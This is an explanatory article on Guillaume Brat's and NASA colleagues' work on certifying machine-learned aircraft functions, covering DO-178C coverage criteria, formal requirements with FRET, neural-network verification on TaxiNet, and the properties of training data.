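# Guillaume Brat on certifying autonomous and machine-learned aircraft systems

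## How aircraft software is certified and why learned functions strain the process

A regulator certifies an aircraft after finding that it and its systems meet the safety rules. For software, that finding rests largely on records of how engineers developed the program and tested it against its requirements. Machine learning fits this process badly because an algorithm derives a trained network's function from examples instead of an engineer writing it. Guillaume Brat, a software researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, has argued, often with colleagues, that learned functions need additional kinds of evidence before a regulator can accept them.

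Brat led Ames's Robust Software Engineering group, which builds tools for checking software. Agogino's *AI Verification Tools* listed Brat and Sandy Lozito as the group's leads in August 2025. A year later, NASA's *Robust Software Engineering* page listed Lozito as acting lead and Brat as a member. Brat and Terry Morris of NASA's Langley Research Center also helped lead NASA's research on assuring complex autonomous systems. The closing workshop for that research was in April 2025.

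### From aircraft requirement to tested code

Development starts from the whole aircraft. If it must stop within a certain length of runway, engineers turn that into requirements on the braking system, then on the brake controller, and finally on the program that computes brake pressure. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA memorandum (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), describes how requirements pass in this way from aircraft function to system, subsystem and "item", the industry's word for a bounded piece of hardware or software. Safety engineers meanwhile work out what would happen if each function failed, and add requirements to prevent or contain the failure. Some design choices made along the way create new requirements. These don't trace back to a higher-level requirement, so engineers must examine their effect on safety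 separately.

DO-178C, an industry standard from 2011, covers the software at the bottom of this chain, but it is not law. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a circular still in force, calls the standard "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing compliance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *AMC 20-115D* (2017) takes the same position and requires any alternative to ensure an equivalent level of software safety. Applicants can therefore use other evidence, but they have to show that it is as good.

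Under DO-178C, developers must maintain traceability, which means keeping links in both directions from each requirement through the design to the code and tests. These links help them find requirements they have not finished implementing, and code that may do something nobody intended because it implements no requirement. Developers also base the tests on the requirements, and include tests with abnormal inputs.

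How much of this a developer must do depends on how bad a failure would be. Software whose failure could be catastrophic is level A. The scale runs down through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor) to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. At level D, the developer must show that the software meets its requirements, but very little about what is inside. Cofer (2023), an engineer at Collins Aerospace, described level D software as in effect a "black box" in the talk *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. From level C upward, the developer must also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests run. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision in the code come out both true and false.

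Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, for which Hayhurst, in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, set out a five-step check. The tests must show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome on its own. Take the decision "A and (B or C)". Three conditions allow eight combinations of true and false, but four tests are enough:

| Test | A | B | C | A and (B or C) |
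|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | true |
| 2 | false | true | false | false |
| 3 | true | false | false | false |
| 4 | true | false | true | true |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the outcome changes. Tests 1 and 3 do the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. A weaker rule, which requires only that each condition and the decision take both values, would accept two tests, one with everything true and one with everything false. Both would pass even if the programmer had typed "A and (B and C)" by mistake. MC/DC on that faulty code would require a test with A and C true and B false, which would expose the error. A decision with n independent conditions usually needs only n + 1 tests, where exhaustive testing needs 2ⁿ, but the work adds up across a whole flight control program.

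### Brat's complaint about ordinary software

Hayhurst and Veerhusen, in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, reported an industry survey in which many developers called MC/DC difficult and its cost exorbitant. Brat's own objection is mainly about timing, but he has also written about cost. In *Reducing V&V cost of flight critical systems*, an undated paper that cites nothing later than 2015, he attributed 75% of software development costs to verification and validation (V&V), which means checking that a product meets its requirements and that the requirements are the right ones. He attributed this mostly to DO-178B, the previous edition of the standard, which relies heavily on testing and high MC/DC coverage.

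Brat's 2017 slides, *Advanced Software V&V for Civil Aviation and Autonomy*, give a different figure, putting V&V at 40 to 50% of software cost. A chart next to that figure splits a typical aviation budget into 50% software V&V, 20% software development and 30% everything else. By that split, V&V is 50/70 of software cost, or about 71%, which is close to the paper's 75%. The "40 to 50%" therefore looks more like a share of the total budget.

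According to both the paper and the slides, developers introduce 80 to 90% of faults somewhere between writing the requirements and writing the code, and the process catches 96% of faults in testing. The paper's text cites no study for either percentage, so they are best taken as a rule of thumb. If they are roughly right, most errors remain in the product through several stages of work, and a team that finds one in testing may have to recode, redesign or even change the requirements. Brat wants tools that catch errors close to where they are introduced. He thinks testing still has an important role, but he wants developers to "fly through testing" because little remains to find.

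Brat also objects that DO-178C, in the words of one of the 2017 slides, "assumes the requirements are correct and complete". If a requirement is wrong, good traceability and full coverage will confirm only that the code implements the wrong requirement. Brat wrote in the paper that many accidents "can be linked to problems in requirements". He does credit DO-178C and its supplement DO-333 for letting developers count formal methods toward certification. These are mathematical techniques that prove or refute a precisely stated property.

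For ordinary software, the certification process is slow and costly, but it works. Morris and Brat (2025) wrote in *R and D on Complex Autonomous Systems Assurance* that the established path may be costly and inefficient, "but it exists". They said it is not clear that there is a path at all for autonomous and AI-enabled systems. An industry standard meant to provide one for machine learning was still in development in 2026, according to Kirov in *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*.

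### What coverage misses in a neural network

A neural network is a short program and a long table of numbers. Each layer takes a list of input values x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of offsets b, and passes every result through a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero:

y = max(0, Wx + b)

In code, this calculation is a few nested loops that run the same way whatever numbers pass through them, so one input executes nearly every line. The only decision that depends on the data is whether a value is negative. That decision has a single condition, and among hundreds of artificial neurons some values will almost certainly fall on each side of zero. A single test can therefore satisfy MC/DC for the whole calculation.

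If the trained weights were replaced with random ones, the code would not change and the same test would cover it just as fully, but the network's answers would be worthless. Structural coverage does not measure the weights, which determine the behaviour that matters for safety.

Researchers have tried to apply the idea to the network itself rather than its code, for instance by requiring tests to activate every neuron. Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, a paper from NASA Langley, judged this easy to achieve "but not very meaningful either". Cofer agreed, because no single neuron, weight or line of code represents a design choice that an engineer could trace to a specific requirement. In hand-written software, code that the tests never run may contain behaviour that nobody asked for, but a network can behave in unwanted ways even when every test runs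 all of its code.

### The argument about learning

The failure of coverage is one result of a broader difficulty. Three of the four premises in the argument for that difficulty come from the 2024 memorandum, which Brat wrote with 13 colleagues. He stated the fourth, about sensors, under his own name.

The memorandum starts from the idea that data carry the detailed requirements. In ordinary development, engineers refine a requirement until a programmer can code it. In supervised learning, where each training example pairs an input with the correct output, the written refinement stops sooner. Nobody writes down which arrangements of pixels make a runway; developers supply labelled pictures of runways instead. Agogino and colleagues say that data "can be seen as instances of the requirements" on the behaviour that a trained model must exhibit. Goodloe gives the example of a developer who has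 gigabytes of bird photographs, and asks what would count as a specification of a hummingbird.

Engineers can still write down the range of conditions and inputs for which they design a component. They call this range the operational design domain, and its parameters might include air temperature, airspeed and altitude. The domain guides data collection, so if engineers leave out fog, they won't look for pictures of runways in fog.

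Traceability then becomes hard for perception. Agogino and colleagues say engineers can readily trace inputs to the parameters of the domain when those inputs are a few physical quantities, but not when a network handles perception. The requirements refer to runways and other aircraft, while the network receives pixels, and no documented chain of refinements connects the two. Agogino and colleagues add that the usual measures of a model's performance, such as its misclassification rate, do not readily relate to the safety objectives that engineers set for the aircraft. A network that is right 99% of the time could be harmless or deadly, depending on which cases it gets wrong.

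According to the memorandum, a network's performance on inputs it was not trained on "can only be empirically determined", because nobody can completely sample a potentially infinite input space. Engineers want to know the average error over everything the network will encounter in service. Since that is unknown, they estimate it using a test set held back from training. The difference between the error on the test set and the error on the training data estimates the generalization gap, which is how much worse the network does on new inputs than on the ones it learned from. This estimate is sound only if the test data are independent of the training data and follow the same distribution, and if that distribution resembles the conditions in service.

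Under a standard statistical bound, a network that makes no error on n independent test inputs has, with 95% confidence, a true error rate below about 3/n. Showing a rate under one in ten million this way takes about 30 million error-free tests, and the result no longer holds if the weather in service differs from the weather in the test set. The memorandum's "only" is perhaps too strong, since its authors also describe proofs that a network's answer stays constant within a small region around a given input. But such a proof does not establish that the answer is correct.

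Brat also noted that autonomous systems use many sensors, which makes the input space very large. Even a team that relied mainly on testing would face "a huge challenge" in covering it. Ten sensors with 100 distinguishable readings each give 10²⁰ combinations. A hand-written program with ten sensors has just as many possible inputs, but its branches sort them into groups that it handles the same way, and a tester can pick cases from each group. A large neural network provides no list of such groups short enough for a tester to use. Brat concluded that engineers should not repeat the "mistake" of relying only on testing when they build autonomous systems. He wrote that they would need methods that work early in development and a deep understanding of the mathematics behind the learning techniques.

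Learned functions therefore lack the customary evidence, but this does not mean they are unsafe, and the difficulty varies a good deal from one function to another. Level D software never needed evidence about its internal workings, so Cofer proposed starting there, with a few additions such as a stated operational design domain. He thought that small networks with a handful of numerical inputs could go as high as level A, given a full process for assuring the learning and a justified claim that no unintended behaviour remains. His examples ranged from fuel measurement, at the simple end, to visual landing, for which he expected the highest levels of assurance to stay out of reach for some time. Much of the work is familiar even in a hard case, because turning a finished model into airborne code and fitting it into the aircraft follow conventional processes, as Agogino and colleagues note.

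### Random training, fixed networks and systems that go on learning

People often say that regulators cannot certify machine learning because it is non-deterministic. The word covers several different things.

Training usually involves chance. The algorithm starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data can produce different networks. This randomness is part of the training process and ends when training ends.

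Training produces a static model, whose parameters do not change in service. On the same hardware, it will normally give the same output for the same input. The operator may later replace it with a retrained version that has new weights, but that is a new static model for engineers to verify, much like a software update.

An adaptive system keeps changing its behaviour in service as it learns from experience. Brat described a NASA prototype for the F-15 fighter, a neural network controller that could learn new flight dynamics after damage to the aircraft and take over from the conventional controller. With such a system, the function running in flight may differ from the one engineers tested on the ground.

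Luuk van Dijk founded Daedalean, which develops machine-learned vision systems for aircraft. At an industry event covered by Aviation Today, he called the worry about non-determinism something of a "red herring". He said that engineers can fully reproduce what such a system does, and that it is also "analyzable". In his view, developers have to show that the data used for training and testing represent the randomness of the real world well enough.

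Van Dijk is right that static models are reproducible, which answers the popular objection that neural networks behave at random. But the NASA argument doesn't rely on randomness, so its premises are almost unaffected. A repeatable network's detailed requirements can still be implicit in its data, with no way to trace a pixel to a requirement, and sensors still multiply the possible inputs. Van Dijk's answer on unseen inputs depends entirely on whether the data are representative, which is the same condition the memorandum attaches to any estimate of performance. The two sides are therefore closer on this point than the phrase "red herring" suggests. Van Dijk's claim that networks are "analyzable" is harder to accept. Anyone can inspect every weight, but Agogino and colleagues report that the complexity and scale of large models limit what formal verification can do with them.

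Van Dijk also made the fair point that nothing in the process, by which he seems to have meant DO-178C, guarantees that a system will fail no more than once in ten million hours of flight. Regulators approve ordinary software on the basis of disciplined work, without a measured failure rate, so requiring networks to prove such a rate would set a new and stricter standard. Still, a reviewer can trace the logic of hand-written code back to a requirement, and there is no equivalent yet for a vision network.

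Neither van Dijk's reply nor the memorandum settles anything for adaptive systems. The memorandum concentrates on feedforward networks, in which information flows one way from input to output, and only on static ones trained offline with supervised learning. Its recommendations don't cover systems like the F-15 controller, or networks trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward), even if their weights are frozen before flight. The memorandum also doesn't specify how much evidence would be enough for a function of a given criticality.

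### When the pilot becomes a monitor

Certification has always covered only part of what keeps an aircraft safe. Goodloe describes a clear division in conventional systems between the hardware and software, which regulators certify, and the human operator, whom they license. Van Dijk remarked that the avionics industry deals with uncertainty by outlawing it and passing it to the pilot. Autonomy changes this division, because someone has to certify functions that a licence used to cover.

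This was a theme of a project that Brat managed for NASA, with Huafeng Yu of Boeing as principal investigator and teams from Collins Aerospace, GE and three universities. In announcing a public meeting for the project, Boeing and NASA's *2022 Autonomy Verification & Validation Workshop*, the organisers predicted that the roles of humans "will shift from controlling to monitoring" as aircraft and ground systems come to rely on machine learning and automated planning. They expected the change to be gradual and to need more and more runtime monitoring, which means observing a system in operation to detect violations of stated properties. They also expected design-time checks to merge with those made in flight.

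The organisers asked where standards such as DO-178C fail to address the assurance needs of the new technologies, and where those standards fail to take into account results that new verification methods can already deliver. The second point is similar to Brat's older complaint about ordinary software. Both were open questions for the project to answer.

The resulting NASA report, *Autonomy Verification & Validation Roadmap and Vision 2045*, came out in January 2023. Cofer, who led the Collins team, summarised it as identifying what autonomous operations need for assurance and certification, with research needs for the short, middle and long term. Another participant, the Center for Autonomy, has a summary under the same title. It singles out learning algorithms as a source of unique verification challenges and says that autonomous systems working alongside people raise regulatory ones. Goodloe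 and Agogino sat on the project's NASA panel, so much of the agreement among these authors is between colleagues.

The project's hardest question may be how to account for the "implicit contributions to safety" that people make in today's aircraft. A pilot who sees something odd on the runway can decide to go around without a software requirement that says to do so. Once a machine has that job, somebody must write the requirement or find data to use in its place.

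## What formal requirements, tests and proofs can show

DO-333, the supplement to DO-178C on formal methods, lets an applicant use mathematical analysis in place of some of the reviews and tests that DO-178C requires. A test shows what a program does with one set of inputs, while a proof can cover every input that a requirement allows. An applicant may skip measuring structural coverage for software it has proved correct, provided it shows by other means that the requirements are complete and that the code does nothing beyond them.

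To earn this credit, engineers must state the property in a notation with a mathematically defined meaning. Their method must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as proved when the property might be false. The applicant must justify every assumption behind the analysis and qualify any tool whose output nobody checks independently. Some testing on the target computer is still required, because a proof about source code does not cover the hardware that runs it.

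### Proofs about ordinary flight software

In the paper on V&V costs, Brat described a case study he and five colleagues did on the guidance system of a scaled-down transport aircraft. They took existing design models in Simulink, a graphical language for control systems, and adapted 20 requirements from those of the Boeing 737. One requirement was that if the pilot has selected both flight path control and altitude control, altitude control takes over within 200 feet of the commanded altitude. CoCoSim, a NASA tool, then translated the models and requirements for analysis by a model checker, a program that explores the states a model can reach.

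The team verified 17 of the 20 requirements. It proved ten directly on the model by k-induction, which involves showing that a requirement holds for the first k steps of any run, and that whenever it has held for k steps in a row, it also holds at the next. The team proved six more by breaking them into smaller requirements. It verified one with testing and a bounded check, which examines runs only up to a fixed length and so is not a full proof. The remaining three concerned behaviour that the model did not include.

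One of the six requirements was that the guidance system must be able to climb at a defined rate, within engine and airspeed limits. The team split it into four statements about when each control engages and what it commands, such as "If not engaged, the Altitude control will not issue a command". To complete the proof, the team had to add by hand the assumptions that the sensor signals are correct and that the aircraft carries out the commands correctly. The first assumption means that the proof does not cover a blocked airspeed sensor, and an applicant using DO-333 would have to justify both.

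Brat's other results come from IKOS, a tool he built with Jorge Navas, Nija Shi and Arnaud Venet. IKOS analyzes C and C++ code without running it. For each variable, it computes a range that contains every value the variable could take. If the range for an array index lies within the array's bounds, the access is safe for all inputs. Otherwise IKOS gives a warning, which may be a false alarm because the range can include values the index never takes.

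The most relevant test program is Gen2, the adaptive neural controller for the F-15. IKOS made 292 checks for buffer overruns, which are attempts to use memory outside an array. It found 254 accesses safe and 18 unreachable, and gave warnings for the other 20 (7%). Brat explained that the network is basically a matrix, a structure that static analysers handle badly. Gen2 also stores the matrix's size at the start of the matrix's own memory, so IKOS had to track some of that memory's contents as well as the position of each access.

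These figures come from the paper's table, which disagrees with its text in places. The text puts warnings below 7% for the programs that had any, but the table gives 11% for FlightZ, a simulator that includes Gen2. The text also explains the warnings on a drone autopilot, but the table lists none for it. The paper defines a sound analyser as one that never reports a false error, whereas DO-333 requires one that never misses a real error.

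The 254 safe accesses stay safe no matter how Gen2's weights change in flight, which is an advantage for an adaptive system. But like structural coverage, this result applies to the code around the learned function. To prove anything about the function itself, engineers first need a requirement for it.

### From English to logic

Brat wrote in the same paper that NASA's tools lacked a way to manage requirements, and that industry avoided formal languages partly because their notations were "too scary". FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, addresses these problems. NASA lists Andreas Katis, Anastasia Mavridou, Tom Pressburger, Johann Schumann and Khanh Trinh as FRET's team.

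A FRET user writes in restricted English with up to six fields: scope, condition, component, timing, response and, more recently, probability. Agogino and colleagues give this example for a neural network (NN) whose output z should match a true value zt:

Whenever (x = xt & y = yt) NN shall immediately satisfy absReal(zt − z) ≤ 0.01

FRET translates it into linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic:

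G((x = xt ∧ y = yt) ⇒ |zt − z| ≤ 0.01)

G means "at every moment", and F means "at some moment, now or later". The restricted grammar removes ambiguities that engineers easily overlook. In ordinary English, "when the camera is obstructed" could mean the whole time it is obstructed or only the moment the obstruction begins.

Precise requirements can still be wrong. One requirement in the 2024 memorandum is meant to say that an aircraft on a taxiway should very rarely turn more than 35 degrees away from the centreline. The formal version mistakenly sets a limit of 0.002 on the probability that the heading error is ever *at most* 35 degrees, so an aircraft pointing straight along the centreline would violate it immediately. FRET includes a simulator that shows users how a requirement behaves on sample signals, which should expose a mistake like this.

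Language models can now translate free English into formulas, but they make similar mistakes. Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Requirements Formalization* that the models often produce incorrect formulas that need extensive validation. Their system, ARTEMIS, combines a language model with simple example runs that help people distinguish between a requirement's possible meanings.

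Once the requirements are formal, FRET can check whether they conflict. A set of requirements is realizable only if some system could meet all of them whatever the environment does. Suppose one requirement is "whenever the tower orders a stop, the brakes shall be on" and another is "whenever an aircraft approaches from behind, the brakes shall be off". These are consistent, because both hold when neither event happens, but they are not realizable, because no system could obey both if the tower ordered a stop while an aircraft was approaching. When a set is unrealizable, FRET finds the smallest groups of conflicting requirements and shows an example run in which the conflict occurs.

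Realizability is the more useful property for a component that must handle any sensor input. But a positive result shows only that a system could meet the requirements, and the trained network may still violate them. According to Agogino and colleagues, FRET also cannot yet check realizability for requirements with probabilities. Brat's 2021 slides, *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, had already listed probabilistic requirements as an extension that FRET needed.

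### Tests that a requirement calls for

A formal requirement also determines which tests are worth running. *A Formal Analysis of Requirements-Based Testing* (Pecheur, Raimondi and Brat, 2009) defined a coverage measure called FLIP. Under FLIP, a run of the system adequately tests one condition in a requirement if the run satisfies the requirement and changing the values of that condition alone could violate the requirement.

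Take "whenever A, then B", or G(A ⇒ B). The implication holds when A is false or B is true. Applying the paper's rules to each condition gives two obligations:

- For A: G(A ⇒ B) ∧ F(¬A ∧ ¬B)
- For B: G(A ⇒ B) ∧ F(A ∧ B)

| A | B | Does the rule hold? | What the case tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | yes | A, since making A true would break the rule |
| true | true | yes | B, since making B false would break the rule |
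| false | true | yes | nothing, since neither change alone would break it |
| true | false | no | this is a violation |

FLIP extends the idea behind MC/DC from decisions in code to requirements about time. Unlike MC/DC, it accepts only runs that satisfy the requirement, because a correct system should have no others. Pecheur and colleagues proved that their formulas pick out exactly the adequate tests if each condition appears only once in the requirement. They also warned that an obligation that cannot be met does not necessarily indicate a fault. For example, if one condition is x ≤ 0 and another is x > 0, no test can change one without changing the other.

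Agogino and colleagues propose applying the same obligations to training data, treating each pair of input and output as a short run. Suppose the rule is "whenever a runway is in view (A), the output is 'runway' (B)". A data set containing only correctly labelled runway pictures meets the obligation for B but not the one for A, which requires a picture that has no runway and isn't labelled "runway". A network trained on this set could learn to answer "runway" every time. A model checker can generate input and output values that meet the missing obligation, and developers could use these to extend the data.

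The memorandum's worked example departs from the 2009 definition. For the requirement on x, y and z above, the memorandum derives the same obligation for x = xt as for y = yt: at some moment the two conditions are not both true, and the error exceeds 0.01. It concludes that neither condition can be tested alone. The rules of Pecheur and colleagues give a stricter obligation for x = xt, in which x differs from xt, y equals yt and the error exceeds 0.01. Changing x alone to xt would then break the requirement. The looser version would also accept an example in which x differs from xt and y differs from yt, which tests neither condition.

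According to the memorandum, this use of FLIP was still under study in 2024. It can identify a missing kind of example, but it cannot show that there are enough examples of each kind, because a single picture satisfies an obligation. It also requires someone to have written the requirement and recorded whether each picture contains a runway.

### Proofs about a neural network

TaxiNet is a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. It uses a camera picture to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle between its heading and the line. A controller uses these estimates to steer. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) analysed a version with 24 layers, using 11,108 pictures from Boeing. Its estimates were off by about 1.2 metres and 7.9 degrees on average.

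The most common proof about networks concerns local robustness. For a network N that assigns labels, an input x₀ and a small distance δ, it states:

for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ, N(x) = N(x₀)

A solver such as Reluplex or its successor Marabou searches for a picture x, within a set distance of a given picture x₀, that the network labels differently. If the solver proves that none exists, the network is robust at x₀. The proof assumes that the label at x₀ is right and covers only pictures within that distance of x₀.

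It also assumes that δ measures the changes that matter. A TaxiNet picture consists of 216,000 numbers, and a slight haze alters nearly all of them, so the hazy picture can be far from the original even though a person sees the same taxiway. DeepCert, a tool from NASA's SafeDNN project on verifying neural networks, checks robustness to haze, blur and contrast directly. Its developers demonstrated it on traffic signs and a standard set of small photographs.

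Păsăreanu and colleagues could not use off-the-shelf robustness checks for TaxiNet because the network outputs numbers instead of labels, its neurons use a smooth function that many tools do not support, and the team did not have the training data. In his 2021 slides, Brat notes that some of NASA's results are similarly limited to networks built from a simpler function, which replaces negative values with zero.

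Prophecy, another SafeDNN tool, runs many inputs through the network and finds patterns of neuron activity that go with a particular output. Each pattern becomes a candidate rule of the form "if these neurons behave this way, the output is P", and a solver tries to prove it. A proved rule covers every input that produces the pattern, including inputs nobody has collected. But people have to look at examples to judge whether the pattern corresponds to something meaningful, such as a visible centreline.

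Agogino and colleagues describe using Prophecy and Marabou to check that TaxiNet's estimated distance stays within 10 metres and its estimated angle within 90 degrees. Their claim that the proofs "provide guarantees of safe behavior" is too strong, because the property limits the network's outputs without comparing them with the aircraft's actual position. A network that always output zero metres and zero degrees would satisfy the property even if the aircraft were rolling onto the grass.

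### Replacing the network with its error rates

Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore stated their requirements for the whole aircraft: it must stay within 8 metres of the centreline and within 35 degrees of its direction. They removed the camera and network from the model, and put in a table of how often the network makes each kind of mistake. To do this they sorted its estimates into classes. For heading, the counts were:

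| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Dividing each row by its total turns this "confusion matrix" into probabilities. For example, when the aircraft points straight ahead, the network classifies it correctly 67.5% of the time. The model then repeats a cycle in which it draws the network's estimate at random from these probabilities, the controller chooses a turn and the aircraft moves. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, calculates the chance that the aircraft eventually leaves the safe limits.

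The first two steps can be worked out by hand from the published model. An aircraft that starts on the line and pointing straight turns right needlessly with probability 0.27, mostly because the network misclassifies "straight" as "left". Once the aircraft is right of the line and pointing right, the chance that the controller turns it right again, past the 35-degree limit, is 0.037. Multiplying the two gives about 0.01, already five times the 0.002 that the NASA memorandum uses as an example limit. The model has a very simple controller and coarse classes, so this is not an estimate for Boeing's aircraft, but it shows how the method uses a network's error rates to calculate the risk to an aircraft.

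The team also tested a guard, made from Prophecy rules that flag when the network is likely to be wrong. If a picture fails the check, the system takes another, and it stops after a set number of failures in a row. Of the 11,108 pictures, 82.1% passed. On those, accuracy rose from 70% to 76% for heading and from 62% to 66% for position. In the two-step calculation, the guard cuts the risk from about 1% to 0.4%.

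The paper's main stated assumptions are that the pictures are representative, independent samples of what the aircraft will encounter, and that conditions do not change over time. For simplicity, it also treats errors in position and heading as independent. The model further assumes that a picture's chance of failing the check does not depend on whether earlier pictures failed, which seems harder to defend. With ten attempts allowed, the chance that all ten fail is then 0.179¹⁰, or about one in 30 million. But if low sun spoils one picture, it will probably spoil the next nine too. The model may therefore understate both the chance of stopping and the chance of repeated steering errors.

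The probabilities are also estimates from limited data. The team calculated confidence intervals to account for this, but only for run-length settings up to four, whereas PRISM alone handled a setting of 30 in under a tenth of a second. The intervals leave out any mistake that never appeared in the data. For example, none of the 2,101 left-pointing pictures was read as right-pointing, but the true rate of that mistake could still be around 0.14%.

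*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) also uses TaxiNet, with a related method that doesn't involve probabilities. It starts with no assumptions about the network's behaviour and calculates which sequences of estimates would keep the aircraft safe. Any network that produces only those sequences is safe in that system. This guarantee is stronger than a probabilistic one, but someone still has to show that the real network meets the condition, or monitor whether it does in operation.

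### When the specification is a data set

In *Assurance of Conventional and Machine Learning Systems*, Goodloe uses the hummingbird example to argue that work on robustness does not really help with the major challenge, a system whose specification "is really a large high-dimensional data set". To verify a system, engineers need an "actionable specification", one precise enough to check. Robustness attracts so much research partly because it is one of the few such properties anyone has found for neural networks, but it does not define which output is correct.

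The objection does not apply to every network. ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones, uses a few inputs such as distance and speed, and experts have written ten properties for its 45 networks. Under one of them, the network should advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is more than about 56,000 feet away and much slower. Solvers can check this directly. Goodloe recommends concentrating on systems of this kind.

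Goodloe seems to be right about perception. In *Formal Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2024), Păsăreanu, who develops many of these tools, also lists the lack of formal specifications among the reasons that networks are hard to analyse. The closed-loop method avoids part of the problem, because "stay within 8 metres of the line" is a usable specification for the aircraft. Goodloe allows for this too. But the error rates still come from labelled pictures, so the reliability of the result depends on those data.

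Agogino and colleagues offer two partial replies. One is to look for features inside the network that correspond to the words in a requirement. If a pattern of neurons stands for "centreline present", engineers can replace those words with the pattern and give the requirement to a solver. On TaxiNet, researchers found patterns for the centreline, shadows and dark skid marks, and the network was accurate when the centreline was present but performed poorly with shadows or skid marks. This method restores some traceability, but the link between pattern and word is learned from labelled examples and can be wrong.

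The other reply is to test against rules like Prophecy's. Testers measure how many of the rules their tests exercise, which is more informative about behaviour than counting active neurons. The rules can also supply expected answers for unlabelled images. However, they come from the network under test, so they may miss a situation it never learned to distinguish. Neither reply provides the independent statement of correct behaviour that Goodloe asks for.

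Network size is another obstacle. Agogino and colleagues concede that formal verification is "often infeasible in real-sized DNN models" (deep neural networks) and that statistical testing is often the most practical choice. Breaking a proof into parts helped with ACAS Xu, but its networks are small.

Recent aviation work continues on the more tractable side of Goodloe's distinction. A 2025 tutorial at Airbus, *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, applied abstract interpretation, the theory behind IKOS, to networks that estimate an aircraft's stopping distance. "Hypersafety" properties compare several runs of a network. For example, one might require that a heavier aircraft never gets a shorter estimate than a lighter one, all else being equal. Engineers can write that rule from physics, without using any images.

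## Data as evidence and the guidance regulators are writing

Physics has no comparable rule for recognising a runway, so engineers have to use examples instead. In a 2024 memorandum, Agogino and colleagues hold that data are instances of requirements. If so, engineers should check data as carefully as they check written requirements. In ordinary development, engineers confirm that the requirements are correct and complete, and Agogino and colleagues call for much the same checks on the data behind a network.

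Unlike a written requirement, which covers every case it describes, a training example covers only one, and many different rules can fit the same examples. If all the runway pictures come from one airport, the network may learn to recognise the hills behind it instead of the runway. Agogino and colleagues warn that data from a single source can encode unintended behaviour.

### Properties of good data

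The memorandum turns the qualities of good requirements into properties of data. The main ones are:

- Representative data reflect the characteristics of the population they come from, in the right proportions.
- Relevant data relate both to what the function is for and to where it will operate.
- Complete data cover the operational design domain, including valid combinations of its parameters.
- Accurate data have values and labels that are close to the truth.
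- Balanced data contain each class of answer about equally often.

Data are valid if they are representative and relevant, and both depend on accuracy and completeness. To call data complete, one must assume that engineers have identified every characteristic that matters.

Balance can conflict with representativeness. Suppose a network looks for debris on runways, and one picture in 1,000 shows debris in service (all figures here are invented). A representative set of 10,000 pictures has only ten with debris, so a network that always answered "clear" would be right 99.9% of the time. A balanced set of the same size has 5,000 pictures with debris and 5,000 without. This gives the network far more debris to learn from, but debris appears 500 times as often as it does in service.

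That matters when engineers test the network. Suppose it catches 99% of debris and raises a false alarm on 1% of clear pictures. On the balanced set, 99% of its alarms would be correct. In 100,000 pictures from service, it would raise 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Only 9% of its alarms would then be correct, and a crew might soon start to ignore them.

Agogino and colleagues recognise that a balanced set from an unbalanced domain is biased, and call this bias desirable for training a classifier. Yet in their summary of data management, they say the data should be both representative and balanced, and that training and test sets should follow the same distribution as the operating environment. A single set can't meet all these requirements when the domain is unbalanced. Engineers could train on balanced data and test on representative data, or measure the error rate for each class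 and weight it by how often that class occurs in service. Both approaches require knowing how common debris is.

### Sorting runway pictures

The memorandum also sorts inputs by where they fall in the operational design domain. Imagine a landing camera that engineers design for daylight, with the sun at least 5 degrees above the horizon, visibility of at least 5 km, and a distance of 0.5 to 4 km from the runway:

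| Picture | Category |
|---|---|
| High sun, 10 km visibility, 2 km from the runway | nominal |
| High sun, 5 km visibility, 2 km from the runway | edge case, with one parameter at its limit |
| Sun at 5 degrees, 5 km visibility, 4 km from the runway | corner case, with several parameters at their limits |
| Night, 10 km visibility, 2 km from the runway | out of domain |

The memorandum cites a 2023 paper by Fateh Kaakai, Ganesh Pai and two others for the categories but doesn't define them in detail. The distinction here between edge and corner cases therefore follows common engineering usage.

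Two further categories cover awkward cases. A "novelty" is an input that the written domain wrongly includes or excludes. A runway under fresh snow at noon meets all three limits above, but if the engineers never considered snow, their description of the domain is faulty. A "singularity" is an input inside the domain for which the system isn't required to give a stable answer. One example might be a picture in which the runway is just entering the frame, where a tiny change could reasonably switch the answer from "no runway" to "runway".

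Engineers can use the categories to divide up the domain and work out how a wrong answer in each part would affect the aircraft. They can then write requirements or limits on use based on those effects. Corner cases may be so rare in service that a representative sample contains almost none, so testers have to look for them deliberately.

### Splitting a video

Even good pictures can give a misleading result if engineers divide them badly into data sets. Brat raised this problem in a May 2021 talk about the first machine-learning guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The guidance, a draft concept paper, covered supervised learning in "Level 1" applications, in which AI assists a human. One of its objectives concerned checking the data, and EASA expected applicants to show that their data sets were independent.

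The network in NASA's case study classified single images, but the images came from video, and frames taken close together are nearly identical. In an invented example, a camera records ten frames a second for ten minutes, giving 6,000 frames. Engineers pick 1,200 at random for testing and train on the other 4,800. About 96% of the test frames will have a training frame a tenth of a second away, so the test mostly measures whether the network can recognise images nearly identical to those it trained on. Brat said this leads to "a large overconfidence" in the network's accuracy, though the slides don't quantify it.

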